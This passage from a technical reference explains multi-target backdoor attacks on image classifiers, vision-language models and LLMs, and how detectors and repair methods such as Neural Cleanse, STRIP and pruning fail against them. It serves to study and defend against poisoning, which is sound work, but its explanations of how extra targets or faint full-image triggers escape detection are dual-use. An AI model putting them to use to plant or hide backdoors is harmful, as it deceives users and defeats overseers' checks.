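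The stripes show the clearest interference. With four targets, more than 97% of the striped images produced one of the attacker's captions, but fewer than a third of those captions were the one assigned to the trigger. The stripes' average success was 27.93%, slightly above the 25% maximum for four triggers that a model cannot tell apart at all. That maximum follows from the same reasoning that limits a pair to a sum of 100%.

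These striped triggers were all the same wave, shifted sideways by different amounts. The model apparently learned to detect the wave largely regardless of where it began. But in Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, a single striped trigger used alongside nine triggers of other kinds produced its own target label more than 99% of the time. A pattern that works very well as one trigger in a mixed set can therefore still be a poor basis for a whole family of triggers.

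The blended triggers, which were different versions of a cartoon picture, kept most of their success, still working 92.75% of the time with eight targets. Every trigger in the tests with two, four and eight targets had 800 altered images, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the differences between those tests. Warping hardly worked even with one target, so its low rates are not evidence of interference.

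MTAttack limits confusion by choosing the triggers together before the model's training begins. The attacker uses a public image encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, and adjusts the triggers until the images carrying each one form a tight cluster, away from the other clusters and from ordinary images. The victim then fine-tunes the model normally on the poisoned captions. With four targets, the attack succeeded 95.55% to 99.43% of the time across three models and two datasets, with at most 4.25% confusion. With eight targets on LLaVA-1.5, the success rate was 96.83% on Flickr-30K and 97.85% on COCO, another collection of captioned photographs.

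The attacker can choose the targets after optimising the triggers. When the team kept four triggers and replaced the captions about people with captions about road signs, 96.80% of the attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, still succeeded.

The advantage over simpler triggers is harder to judge on Qwen2.5-VL. With a single target on Flickr-30K, the blended trigger succeeded only 27% of the time and VL-Trojan only 4%, so something other than interference between targets was limiting them. Part of the reason may be that the single-target tests used 400 altered images instead of 800.

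A stranger result came on COCO, where VL-Trojan with four targets had 0.05% success and 70.08% confusion. A model that could not tell the triggers apart would still have produced the right target about a quarter of the times it produced any target. A rate near zero means the model did distinguish the triggers to some degree but matched them to the wrong captions, perhaps because of an error in the experiment. The results on LLaVA-1.5 are therefore better evidence that separating the triggers restores the pairing, although the gain over plain blended pictures there is only about six points.

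Poorly chosen triggers can also ruin a model's captions for clean photographs. GPT-4o scored Qwen2.5-VL's captions for such photographs out of 100. The average score was 2.47 after training on Flickr-30K with two striped triggers, compared with 82.05 with four MTAttack triggers.

### Names as triggers in a language model

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* used three names as triggers, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". The team added each name to 150 of roughly 5,000 training examples, in tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. In Llama 3.2-3B, one of the three models they tested, "James Bond" succeeded 89.45% of the time alone and 88.21% with the other names. Another run with "James Bond" alone gave 86.76%, so a difference of one or two points means little.

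The three trigger names left the model's ordinary errors almost unchanged. "Tom Jerry", a name that was not a trigger, produced the attacker's label about 20% of the time whether the model had learned one trigger or three. These results suggest that multiple triggers don't necessarily reduce accuracy in text models. However, this model was pretrained and had three triggers, while Gao and colleagues' LSTM had ten.

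The paper describes a single target label, so this appears to be a shared-target trojan, but it includes a useful test of similarity. A language model turns each word into an embedding, and words it treats alike have similar embeddings. The team trained "James Bond" alongside other names with embeddings either close to its own, such as "Jim Bar", or further away. The table gives attack success in per cent.

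| Test phrase | Trained alone | With close names | With distant names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.76 | 88.16 | 88.21 |
| "James" | 42.73 | 70.90 | 43.00 |
| "James" and "Bond", 20 words apart | 43.72 | 86.43 | 45.73 |

With similar names in the training data, the model responded to a much wider range of phrases. Similarly, the checkerboard triggers needed far fewer examples when they shared a target. This wider response would probably become a disadvantage if "James Bond" and "Jim Bar" had different targets, because "James" alone might then produce either target. The film-review task has only two labels, so testing more than two targets would require a different task.

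### A thousand trojans in one language model

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used far more trojans. The abstract in NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* mentions thousands, but the task description on CodaLab, which hosted the competition, gives the number as 1,000. Each trojan was a pair of text strings, a trigger and a target, and the organisers had fine-tuned the model to write the target when it received the trigger.

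The thousand trigger-target pairs had only 100 different targets, each with ten triggers, according to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, a post by entrants. In one pair, a harmless sentence about investing income made the model write a command that tampers with a computer's system files.

These triggers were complete prompts, so the model could learn each pair much as it would memorise a question and its answer. A sticker, by contrast, has to work on any sign. A thousand prompt triggers in one model are therefore weaker evidence about interference than the 384 patches that Harikumar and colleagues tested on faces.

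Entrants received the model's weights, all the target strings and some of the triggers as examples, and had to find the remaining triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entries had a recall of about 0.16, where recall measures how closely the submitted triggers match the planted ones. Sentences sampled at random from text similar to the example triggers scored about as well. Random sentences would hardly ever match a planted trigger exactly, so the measure must give credit for partial overlap, and a recall of 0.16 does not mean that anyone found 16% of the triggers.

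Finding some text that made the model write a given target was much easier. Many strings that nobody had planted also produced the target, and Maloyan and colleagues found these unintended triggers difficult to distinguish from the real ones. A defender who knows exactly what harmful output to look for may therefore find text that produces it and still not know the attacker's trigger.

The competition tested methods from 2023, so its recall figure may no longer be the best a defender can achieve. Newer attacks have also moved beyond fixed pairs of strings. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to behave in four ways, each tied to its own token that the user never sees. The first token leaves the model's reasoning and answer correct, the second makes it skip a necessary step, the third adds a false step but keeps the right answer, and the fourth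 makes both the reasoning and the answer wrong.

A separate program chooses which of these behaviours appears by counting the different trigger words in the conversation and passing the model a later token as the count rises. Imu and colleagues report that the reasoning deteriorated step by step, as intended, across several models and tasks. Their attacker needs more access than one who only supplies training data, because the counting program has to run between the user and the model.

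## Why searching for one unusual class fails

Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually has its weights and a few clean images, but neither the training data nor the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, needs only the weights and clean images. For each class, it estimates the smallest patch that would make the classifier assign images from all other classes to that class. A trojan makes this patch unusually small for its target class, so Neural Cleanse flags any class whose patch is much smaller than the rest. This comparison only works if most classes are clean, and an attacker with many triggers can target at least half of them.

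### Searching for a trigger in every class

Neural Cleanse first treats one class, $t$, as a possible target and searches for a small change that makes the network classify clean images of every other class as $t$. This search is called trigger inversion. The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which holds the new colours, and a mask $m$, which sets the pattern's opacity at each pixel from 0 to 1. Blending them with an image $x$, in the same way as the patches of Harikumar and colleagues, gives $A(x,m,\Delta)$.

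The network's weights stay fixed during the search. Only the mask and the pattern change, and the program looks for the pair that minimises

$$\sum_{x\in X} L\big(f_\theta(A(x,m,\Delta)),\,t\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

where $X$ is the defender's set of clean images. The first part is small when the altered images receive the label $t$. The second part is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search favours small ones. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ as the search runs so that the final change works on more than 99% of the clean images.

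In the traffic-sign example, a search for "yield" can find a pattern close to the triangle sticker, which covers few pixels. For a class without a trigger, the search has to find a change that makes every other sign look like that class, which normally takes many more pixels.

Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, this took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. A shorter version took 1.3 hours. It stops early and completes the search only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others.

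The table compares the planted and recovered triggers in six networks with one target each. Size is the sum of the mask values, so an opaque 4×4 patch has size 16.

| Network | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 |
| PubFig (65 faces) | 576 | 171.11 |
| Trojan Square (2,622 faces) | 3,481 | 311.24 |
| Trojan Watermark (2,622 faces) | 3,598 | 574.24 |

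The recovered triggers are smaller because the search drops every pixel that the network does not need. In the last two networks, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the search found a much smaller pattern in a different place that set off the same trojan. These differences don't matter for detection, which depends only on the size of the recovered trigger.

### The anomaly index

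The last step decides which sizes are suspiciously small. Let $s_k$ be the size of the recovered trigger for class $k$, and let $M$ be the median of all the sizes. The anomaly index of class $k$ is

$$a_k=\frac{|s_k-M|}{1.4826\times \operatorname{median}_j\,|s_j-M|}$$

The median in the denominator, known as the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between a class's trigger size and $M$. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so an index of 2 means two standard deviations from the median. Neural Cleanse flags a class only if its index is above 2 and its trigger size is below the median, because an unusually large trigger only means that the class is hard to reach.

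All six networks in the table had a class with an index above 3, and no class in the matching clean networks reached 2. The method also flagged one non-target class in Trojan Square and 23 in YouTube Face.

### One, three and seven targets among ten classes

Invented sizes for a classifier with ten classes show how the index reacts to more targets.

| Targets | Sizes of the ten recovered triggers | Median | Median absolute deviation | Index of the smallest |
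|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106, 109, 112 | 101 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 18, 20, 22, 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106, 109 | 99 | 6 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 98, 100, 105 | 21.5 | 3 | 1.0 |

With one target, the smallest size is 81 below the median, which gives an index of 81 / (1.4826 × 5.5) = 9.9. With three targets, the median still falls among the clean classes, and all three targets have an index above 8. An index based on the mean and standard deviation would be only about 1.5 for the smallest of the three, because the targets would lower the mean and increase the standard deviation.

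With seven targets, the median is 21.5, which is the size of a trojan trigger. The smallest size is only 4.5 below it, so its index is 1.0 and the network passes. The method therefore fails because most classes are targets, not simply because there is more than one target.

The three clean classes now have anomaly indices between 17 and 19, but Neural Cleanse ignores them because their triggers are unusually large, and it flags only unusually small ones. A defender who flagged both would notice that the network was abnormal, but would blame the clean classes instead of the attack's targets. Flagging both would also raise false alarms in clean networks where one class happens to need a large trigger.

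An even split between target and non-target classes is enough to hide the targets. If five sizes are close to 20 and five are close to 100, the median is about 60 and every class is about 40 away from it. Each index is then about 40 divided by 1.4826 × 40, or 0.67. A two-class classifier always produces this result, because two numbers are always equally far from their median. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, point out more generally that this kind of comparison needs a good number of non-target classes to establish what is normal.

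A fixed cut-off, such as treating any mask size around 20 as suspicious, is not a reliable substitute for the comparison. Xiang and colleagues examined this option on two-class problems drawn from several image collections. Within one collection, the sizes for target and non-target classes were generally easy to separate, but no single cut-off worked for all the collections, partly because larger images lead to larger masks. To set the cut-off, a defender would need known clean and trojaned networks for the same task, and somebody who downloads a model rarely has them.

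Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes are clean, reasoning that an attacker is unlikely to risk detection by putting many trojans into one model. With their detector, however, adding trojans lowers that risk, because each additional target makes the others look more normal.

### Limits well below a majority

The made-up sizes suggest that Neural Cleanse should work until about half the classes are targets. But it failed with far fewer targets when Wang and colleagues tested it on their multi-target networks.

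| Network | Classes | Most targets at which detection worked | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |
| PubFig | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |

The likely reason is that real clean classes differ more in size than the invented ones, which all lie between 92 and 112. Suppose the sizes are 20, 50, 65, 80, 90, 95, 100, 110, 125 and 140, and only the first belongs to a target. Its index is 2.2, just enough to flag it. If the attacker adds a trigger for the class with size 100 and its size falls to 22, the highest index among the two targets is only 1.5. Two targets out of ten are now enough to escape detection, although both sizes are less than half that of the smallest clean class.

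The following estimate of the effect for traffic signs is original to this reference. It assumes that the clean sizes follow a normal distribution and that all the targets have the same small size. With one target among 43 classes, the index exceeds 2 if the target is at least 2.1 standard deviations below the clean average. The required distance rises to 3.0 standard deviations with eight targets and 4.3 with 13. The extra targets pull the median towards their own size and raise the median absolute deviation, and both changes lower the targets' index.

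A trigger's size cannot be less than zero, so a target's trigger may not be able to fall that far below the average. If the trigger sizes for clean classes average 100 with a standard deviation of 30, a 4×4 patch of size 16 lies 2.8 standard deviations below the average. Neural Cleanse would flag this target if it were the only one but miss it if it were one of eight. The real sizes may not follow a normal distribution, but a similar limit would explain why detection on traffic signs became very difficult beyond eight targets.

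An attacker can reach these limits. Wang and colleagues found that the digit, traffic-sign and PubFig networks could hold a trigger for every class without losing clean accuracy. Average attack success dropped noticeably only in the YouTube Face network, once more than 15.6% of its classes had triggers. The limit of 375 targets for that network may therefore partly reflect triggers that worked poorly.

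The anomaly index discarded useful information from the search, which still recovered the correct trigger for every target in these tests. In the traffic-sign networks, every target also had a smaller trigger than every clean class. Wang and colleagues point out that a person looking at the recovered patterns could have recognised them.

Experience in the TrojAI programme also supports keeping the search for triggers. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. A detector can invert triggers in the same way and then judge each class on its own, as the detectors of Xiang and colleagues and of Harikumar and colleagues do.

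### Several triggers for one target

With a shared-target trojan, only one class is unusual, however many triggers lead to "speed limit", so the comparison between classes works normally. But the search returns only one mask and one pattern per class, and any single trigger is enough to produce that result, so the search can miss the others.

Wang and colleagues saw this in the traffic-sign network whose triggers were nine white squares in different positions. One run of Neural Cleanse found one of the nine. They then retrained the network on correctly labeled images carrying the recovered trigger, which removed that trigger but left others active. After three rounds of searching and retraining, each of the nine succeeded less than 5% of the time. The same procedure reduced success rates to below 1% on digits, 5% on YouTube Face and 4% on PubFig.

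The nine squares had the same shape and colour, so training against one may have also weakened the others. This could explain why three rounds were enough for nine triggers. A square, a triangle and a striped patch that all lead to "speed limit" have less in common and might need a round each. The defender also doesn't know how many triggers there are, and a network that no longer has an unusual class could still contain a trigger that the search missed.

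### An F1 score of zero

Harikumar and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on their networks with randomly coloured patches. They measured the result with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of trojans that the detector finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct alarms, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed trojans. A perfect detector scores 1. Neural Cleanse scored 0.0 on all four datasets, both for detecting which networks had a trojan and for identifying the target classes.

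A score of zero means there were no correct alarms. The calculation with seven targets predicts this for digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, because about 70% of the classes had a trigger. The face network had 384 targets among 1,283 classes (29.9%), slightly more than the 375 at which detection still worked for Wang and colleagues.

However, the test was small, with only one clean network and two trojaned ones per dataset. Neural Cleanse also flagged all four clean networks, so it gave the wrong answer for all 12 networks. Too many targets can explain the eight missed trojans but not the four false alarms, because a clean network has no targets.

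A threshold of 2 should produce some false alarms. If the sizes in a clean network followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of classes would lie more than two standard deviations below the median. The chance of at least one such class would be about 21% with ten classes, 63% with 43 and almost 100% with 1,283. False alarms on traffic signs and faces would then be unsurprising, but false alarms on both digits and CIFAR-10 as well would be unlikely. Wang and colleagues had no false alarms on their own clean networks for digits, traffic signs and YouTube Face, so differences in the networks or settings probably contributed.

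Running Neural Cleanse on a single-target network would have shown whether it worked at all in this set-up. The team trained such a network, with one BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, but used it to test their own detector. The zeros are consistent with many targets causing the failure, but Wang and colleagues' tests with increasing numbers of targets are better evidence.

### Four detectors on ten kinds of trigger

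Li and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and three other detectors (MMBD, UMD and RNP-U) on networks with their ten different triggers. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

The detectors did well on All2One networks, where all ten triggers share a target. Their AUROC was nearly 50% lower on All2All networks, where the target depends on the true class, and about 40% lower on All2Random networks. Drops of this size from near 100% leave a detector at or slightly above chance. RNP-U, which removes the network's ability to do its ordinary task before looking for a trojan, did best throughout. None of the four detectors could identify the target classes in the All2All and All2Random networks.

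Li and colleagues attribute both drops to every class being a target, which means no class stands out. This explanation is roughly right for All2Random. If the team drew ten targets independently from ten classes, at least half of the classes would be targets in about 98% of such networks. Neural Cleanse would then have too few clean classes for its comparison.

The search fails on All2All networks for another reason. Their triggered images scatter over many classes, so there is no single shortcut to find. For trojans that affect only some true classes, Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for every pair of true class and target class. With ten classes there are 90 pairs, and an All2All trojan makes only ten of them unusual, so the comparison could work again. This method succeeded on a digit network with one affected pair, but the team did not test it on a full All2All trojan.

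Searching by source-target pairs wouldn't help against a multi-target trojan. If seven of ten classes are targets, 63 of the 90 pairs are unusual, which is 70%, the same as the share of unusual classes.

Li and colleagues also measured the size of the trigger recovered for each class in a ResNet-18 network with 10% of the data poisoned. The sizes did not reveal the targets, whereas in the earlier traffic-sign networks every target had a smaller trigger than every clean class. The kinds of trigger probably account for the difference. The earlier triggers were all small patches, while those of Li and colleagues also included stripes, blended pictures, photo filters and warping. A photo filter's target class may not be easy to reach with a small patch, so its recovered trigger can be about as large as a clean class's.

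### The assumptions that break

Neural Cleanse relies on several assumptions about the trojan, and breaking each one has a different effect.

| Assumption | What breaks it | Effect on Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| One target, or at least few | Triggers for many classes | Small sizes become normal and the network passes |
| One trigger per target | Several triggers for the same class | It flags the class but finds one trigger at a time |
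| A fixed position | A trigger that works anywhere in the image | Unclear, because no test isolates it |
| A small patch | A large or full-image trigger | The network can pass even with a single target |

Neural Cleanse searches for one mask for all images, but this does not require the trigger to have a fixed position. If the triangle works anywhere, it also works in the top left corner of every image, so a mask in that corner is a valid solution. Free placement might still slow the search by offering hundreds of equally good positions. Harikumar and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse as a defence against triggers that always appear in the same place, and their own patches could appear anywhere. But their experiment also changed the number of targets, so it cannot separate the two effects, and the number of targets is enough to explain the failure.

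The assumption about size matters much more, and it is unrelated to the number of targets. Wang and colleagues enlarged a single white square in the traffic-sign network from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels. Beyond 14×14 pixels, about 19% of the image, the recovered trigger was no smaller than those of clean classes and the index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for YouTube Face. They attribute the variation to the number of classes, because a network with more classes tends to need larger changes to reach a clean class, so a large trigger can still be unusually small by comparison.

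A full-image trigger can exceed these limits while remaining hard to see, because its size is the sum of its mask values over all pixels. A pattern blended over a 32×32 image at 10% strength has a mask value of 0.1 at each of 1,024 pixels, so its size is about 102. An opaque 4×4 patch is much easier to see but has a size of only 16. In the invented classifier, a size of 102 would place the blended trigger's target in the middle of the clean classes.

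*Checkerboard* (2026) confirms this with a faint pattern that covers the whole image and leads to one target. Neural Cleanse gave the trojaned networks an anomaly index of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a larger-image dataset, both well below 2. DeBackdoor, a newer detector that tries triggers from a fixed set of templates instead of comparing classes, also missed these networks. Its best trigger for the true target class worked on only 7% of CIFAR-10 images and 0.6% of the larger ones.

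*BEAGLE* (2023) describes the wider problem that a search designed for one kind of trigger may fail on another if the defender doesn't know which kind to expect. One example is WaNet, a slight warping of the image that Li and colleagues included among their ten triggers. A search that uses a mask and a pattern can change pixels' colours but can't move pixels, so it can't directly reproduce a warp. An attacker who combines patches, warps and colour shifts in one network can therefore hide some targets because there are many of them, and others because of the form of their triggers.

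## Filtering inputs and repairing a model with several trojans

A defender who cannot tell whether a classifier contains a trojan can still check each image individually before trusting the classifier's answer. This filtering does not compare classes, so the large number of targets that defeats Neural Cleanse should not affect it. A defender who suspects a trojan can instead try to remove it from the network. Removal is harder with several triggers, because the attacker needs only one to keep working.

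### Blending each image with clean ones

A trigger works on almost any image, so it should also work on a blend of two images. *STRIP* uses this to test incoming images. The defender overlays the incoming image on several clean images, one at a time, and runs each blend through the classifier. When a plain stop sign is blended with a "keep left" sign, the blend contains features of both, so the network's prediction becomes uncertain. If the stop sign carries the triangle sticker, the network classifies nearly every blend as "yield".

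The filter measures this uncertainty as entropy. With $N$ blends and $M$ classes, let $p_{n,i}$ be the probability that the network gives class $i$ on blend $n$. The score of the incoming image $x$ is

$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

If the network gives one class 99.9% and another 0.1%, the entropy of that blend is about 0.01 bits. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% give about 1.3 bits. The filter flags images whose average entropy is unusually low.

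The formula measures the network's confidence in its label for each blend, not whether the label stays the same across blends, so a network that confidently predicted a different label each time would also score low. In practice, a network is rarely confident about two overlaid photographs unless a trigger is present.

The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger, by measuring the entropy of clean images and choosing what share of them the filter may wrongly reject. In one CIFAR-10 test, clean images averaged 0.97 bits with a standard deviation of 0.30, and rejecting 1% of them put the threshold at 0.28 bits. The filter caught all 2,000 triggered images, none of which scored above 0.00000001 bits. The tests mostly used 100 blends per image, but ten were enough on traffic signs. With ten, the check took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification.

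### Several targets in images, text and sound

The score doesn't depend on which class the network is certain of, so the triangle's confident "yield" and the yellow square's confident "speed limit" both score low. *STRIP* confirmed this with a CIFAR-10 classifier that had ten digit-shaped triggers, each with its own target. When the filter rejected 0.5% of clean images, it missed at most 0.1% of the images with any one trigger. For most of the triggers, every triggered image scored lower than every clean one. The filter also caught every triggered image when all ten triggers led to the same class.

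Gao and colleagues adapted the filter to text by replacing 70% of the words in a complaint with distinctive words from other complaints. With ten triggers and ten targets, the filter missed fewer than 3% of the complaints containing each trigger when the defender let it reject 5% of clean ones. When the defender allowed only 0.5% or 1%, it missed far more complaints with some triggers, because a few clean complaints had very low entropy and lowered the threshold.

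The number of targets is probably not the cause. The filter had the same weakness on a similar text network with a single trigger, where it missed 1.3% of triggered complaints at the 5% setting but 36.9% at the 0.5% setting. On the speech classifier with two noises and two targets, it missed 3.65% and 2.45% of triggered recordings when it rejected 3% of clean ones.

The filter works well only when the trigger strongly controls the model's output. Gao and colleagues tested it on a public trojaned traffic-sign model whose trigger succeeded 97.44% of the time, somewhat less often than in their own image networks. The filter missed 7.3% of triggered images while rejecting 3% of clean ones.

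Interference could therefore hide triggers from the filter. If a network cannot distinguish two triggers and gives each of their targets a probability of 50%, the entropy is one bit, well above the threshold of 0.28 in the CIFAR-10 example. This follows from the formula, but it could not be tested with the digit-shaped triggers because each of them worked every time. The attacker would gain little from such a pair anyway, since each trigger would often produce the other's label.

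### Seven patches that the filter missed

Harikumar and colleagues got the opposite result. They ran STRIP on their CIFAR-10 network with seven 8×8 patches that could appear anywhere in the image, and set the threshold to reject 1% of clean images. The entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped so much that the threshold could not separate them, and they concluded that STRIP fails completely against their attack. They explain that STRIP works only if the trigger lies away from the main object, because otherwise blending spoils the trigger.

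The number of targets alone cannot explain the failure, since the filter caught ten triggers with ten targets on the same dataset. Placement is a more plausible cause, but Harikumar and colleagues did not test it separately. Their patches also had random colours, whereas the earlier triggers were digit shapes, and the two teams used different networks.

It is also unclear why the middle of an image should be so much worse than a corner, because blending changes every pixel. In an equal blend, a patch pixel of 200 over a clean pixel of 40 becomes 120 wherever it is. The clean image underneath may explain the difference. If its corner shows plain sky, the patch keeps its pattern at half the contrast, while in the middle the pattern is mixed with the edges and colours of another object.

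Covering the object is not enough to defeat the filter, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. *STRIP* also tested a Hello Kitty picture laid faintly over the whole image, including the object, and every triggered image still had a lower entropy than every clean one. But the network can recognise a picture of that size in many places, while an 8×8 patch covers only 6% of a CIFAR-10 image and can disappear under a busy background. One could settle the question by running the filter on the same seven patches twice, first with all of them in a corner and then with all of them over the object.

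### Four ways to repair a network

Repair methods start from the finished network and usually a small set of clean images. They differ in how they look for the trojan.

Fine-tuning continues training on clean images to try to remove the network's trigger rules. But clean images contain no triggers, so the units that respond to triangles stay at zero on clean signs, and training is unlikely to change them much.

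In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean images through the network and removes the neurons that respond least, usually with some fine-tuning afterwards. This works if the trojan has its own neurons, which stay mostly inactive on clean images. If the trojan shares neurons with the recognition of ordinary objects, those neurons respond to clean images and the method keeps them.

In neural attention distillation, the defender fine-tunes one copy of the network on clean images to serve as a teacher, then trains a second copy so that its intermediate layers respond most strongly to the same parts of each image as the teacher's do. How well this works depends partly on how much of the trojan fine-tuning removed from the teacher.

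Adversarial neuron pruning looks for sensitive neurons instead of silent ones. It searches for small changes to the neurons' weights that most reduce accuracy on clean images. In a trojaned network, such changes easily push clean images into the target class, and the neurons involved tend to be those that implement the trojan. The method removes these neurons and keeps the ones necessary for the ordinary task.

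All four can remove one trigger rule and leave another. If a repair removes the units that respond to triangles, the model again classifies a stop sign with a triangle as a stop sign, but it still classifies one with a yellow square as "speed limit". Triggers that share a target label all raise that label's score and may do so through some of the same units, so removing those units can weaken several triggers at once.

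### What survived the repairs

Harikumar and colleagues tried two of these methods on their CIFAR-10 network with seven targets. Fine-pruning did not help, because attack success and clean accuracy both stayed high until almost all the neurons had been pruned, and then fell together.

Distillation did better, reducing attack success from 100% to 55.09%, but that was still too high for a user to rely on the repaired network. Clean accuracy fell from 94.39% to 90.01%. The repaired network classified only 47.7% of the triggered images correctly. This share and the attack success rate add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some images already belonged to the target class and counted towards both.

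Li and colleagues compared five methods on CIFAR-10 networks with all ten of their triggers, giving each method 500 clean images. The fifth method, the Anti-Backdoor Model, exploits interactions between triggers and leaves the original network unchanged. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then average attack success, in per cent.

| Repair method | Shared target (All2One) | Source-dependent (All2All) | Random targets (All2Random) |
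|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.98 / 98.21 | 93.44 / 82.45 | 93.20 / 88.33 |
| Fine-tuning | 91.40 / 79.85 | 91.80 / 70.31 | 91.10 / 86.28 |
| Fine-pruning | 83.00 / 65.09 | 87.60 / 64.26 | 86.80 / 80.07 |
| Attention distillation | 85.50 / 30.79 | 85.40 / 53.54 | 87.18 / 62.88 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 85.30 / 9.74 | 86.60 / 67.54 | 86.40 / 79.12 |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 89.51 / 23.67 | 89.20 / 49.30 | 89.40 / 68.05 |

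Separate targets made the largest difference to adversarial neuron pruning. After pruning, attacks succeeded 9.74% of the time on average when the triggers shared a target and 79.12% when each had a random one. With one target, damaged neurons push clean images into a single class. With several, the search for the most damaging change may settle on the easiest target and miss the neurons that serve the others.

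The results for single triggers fit this explanation. With random targets, adversarial pruning reduced the success of the warping trigger from 100% to 3.04%, but the Dynamic trigger still succeeded 100% of the time and the smooth pattern 98.92%. The good average for a shared target is also misleading, because the stripe trigger still succeeded 42.86% of the time and an attacker can choose which trigger to use.

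Pruning also raised the success rates of both checkerboards, from 39.41% to 83.55% for the altered one and from 55.68% to 65.53% for the plain one. The two new rates add up to 149%, but the sum could be at most 100% if the network could not distinguish the patterns. If the figures are right, the network had stored some of the difference between them without using it.

Some of the figures may be wrong, though. With random targets, fine-pruning and distillation have identical success rates for four of the ten triggers (43.52%, 86.28%, 91.54% and 99.11%). Two methods this different are unlikely to agree to the second decimal place four times, so a copying error is likely. A few of the averages also differ from the mean of their columns by up to about two points. Neither problem affects the contrast for adversarial neuron pruning, whose averages are consistent with the individual results.

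The table is good evidence that a model is harder to repair when its triggers have separate targets than when they share one. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning fails because there are ten triggers, since the table has no row for a single trigger with a single target. With only 500 clean images, fine-tuning might have failed against some of these triggers even if each had been the only one in the model.

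### Unlearning before removal

Li and colleagues suggest combining methods. In preliminary tests, they first used unlearning to expose the trojan and then removed it with a second method, such as fine-tuning or adversarial neuron pruning. They report that attack success fell to 3% or less and that clean accuracy stayed above 90%.

This would be much better than anything in the paper's table, but the paper gives no detailed results and does not name the dataset, the network or the labelling. The labelling matters most because it determines how large the improvement is. Adversarial pruning alone already reached 9.74% for triggers with a shared target, so 3% would be a useful improvement there. If the triggers had random targets, going from 79.12% to 3% would come close to solving the problem. The paper also leaves unclear whether the 3% applies to every trigger or only to the average.

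### Are several triggers just several ordinary trojans?

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, by contrast, argues that a network with distinct triggers for distinct targets effectively contains several ordinary trojans, so some existing defences can mitigate them. It predicts that source-dependent trojans will resist more defences because their target changes with the input's true class.

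The paper tested six defences on source-dependent trojans in CIFAR-10 networks, with a 3×3 white square as the trigger and 5% of the data poisoned. Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse were among them, the latter followed by retraining on the triggers it recovered. The other four try to pick out the poisoned examples:

- Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for training examples whose loss falls unusually fast, then makes the network unlearn them.
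- The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B) also assumes that networks learn poisoned examples faster, and uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one.
- IBD-PSC amplifies some of the network's internal parameters and looks for inputs whose label doesn't change.
- SCALE-UP does the same after multiplying the pixel values of the input.

IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP only detect triggered inputs, so the researchers used them to select suspicious training examples and then applied the unlearning step from Anti-Backdoor Learning. The table shows the remaining attack success rate as a percentage, averaged over five runs.

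| Targets | No defence | Anti-Backdoor Learning | V&B | IBD-PSC | SCALE-UP | Neural Cleanse | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 86.0 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 46.6 | 90.3 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 81.2 | 85.7 | 51.6 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 47.1 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 72.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 5.8 |

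Every defence worked well against attacks with one target. With two or more targets, the attack success rate stayed above 70% in 14 of the 24 cases and fell below 20% in only three. Losses measured during training help to explain this. The loss on poisoned examples fell quickly only when there was one target. With ten targets, it was higher than the loss on clean examples, so a defence that looks for easily learned examples will select the wrong ones.

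Fine-pruning is the exception, as it cut the attack's success rate to 5.8% with ten targets, though only to 47.1% with eight. The paper attributes the method's failures to source-dependent trojans relying on the same neurons as the ordinary task, because they must first recognise the true class. But that should apply to ten targets at least as much as to two. With eight targets, the standard deviation between runs was 40.4 points, so the pruning probably succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

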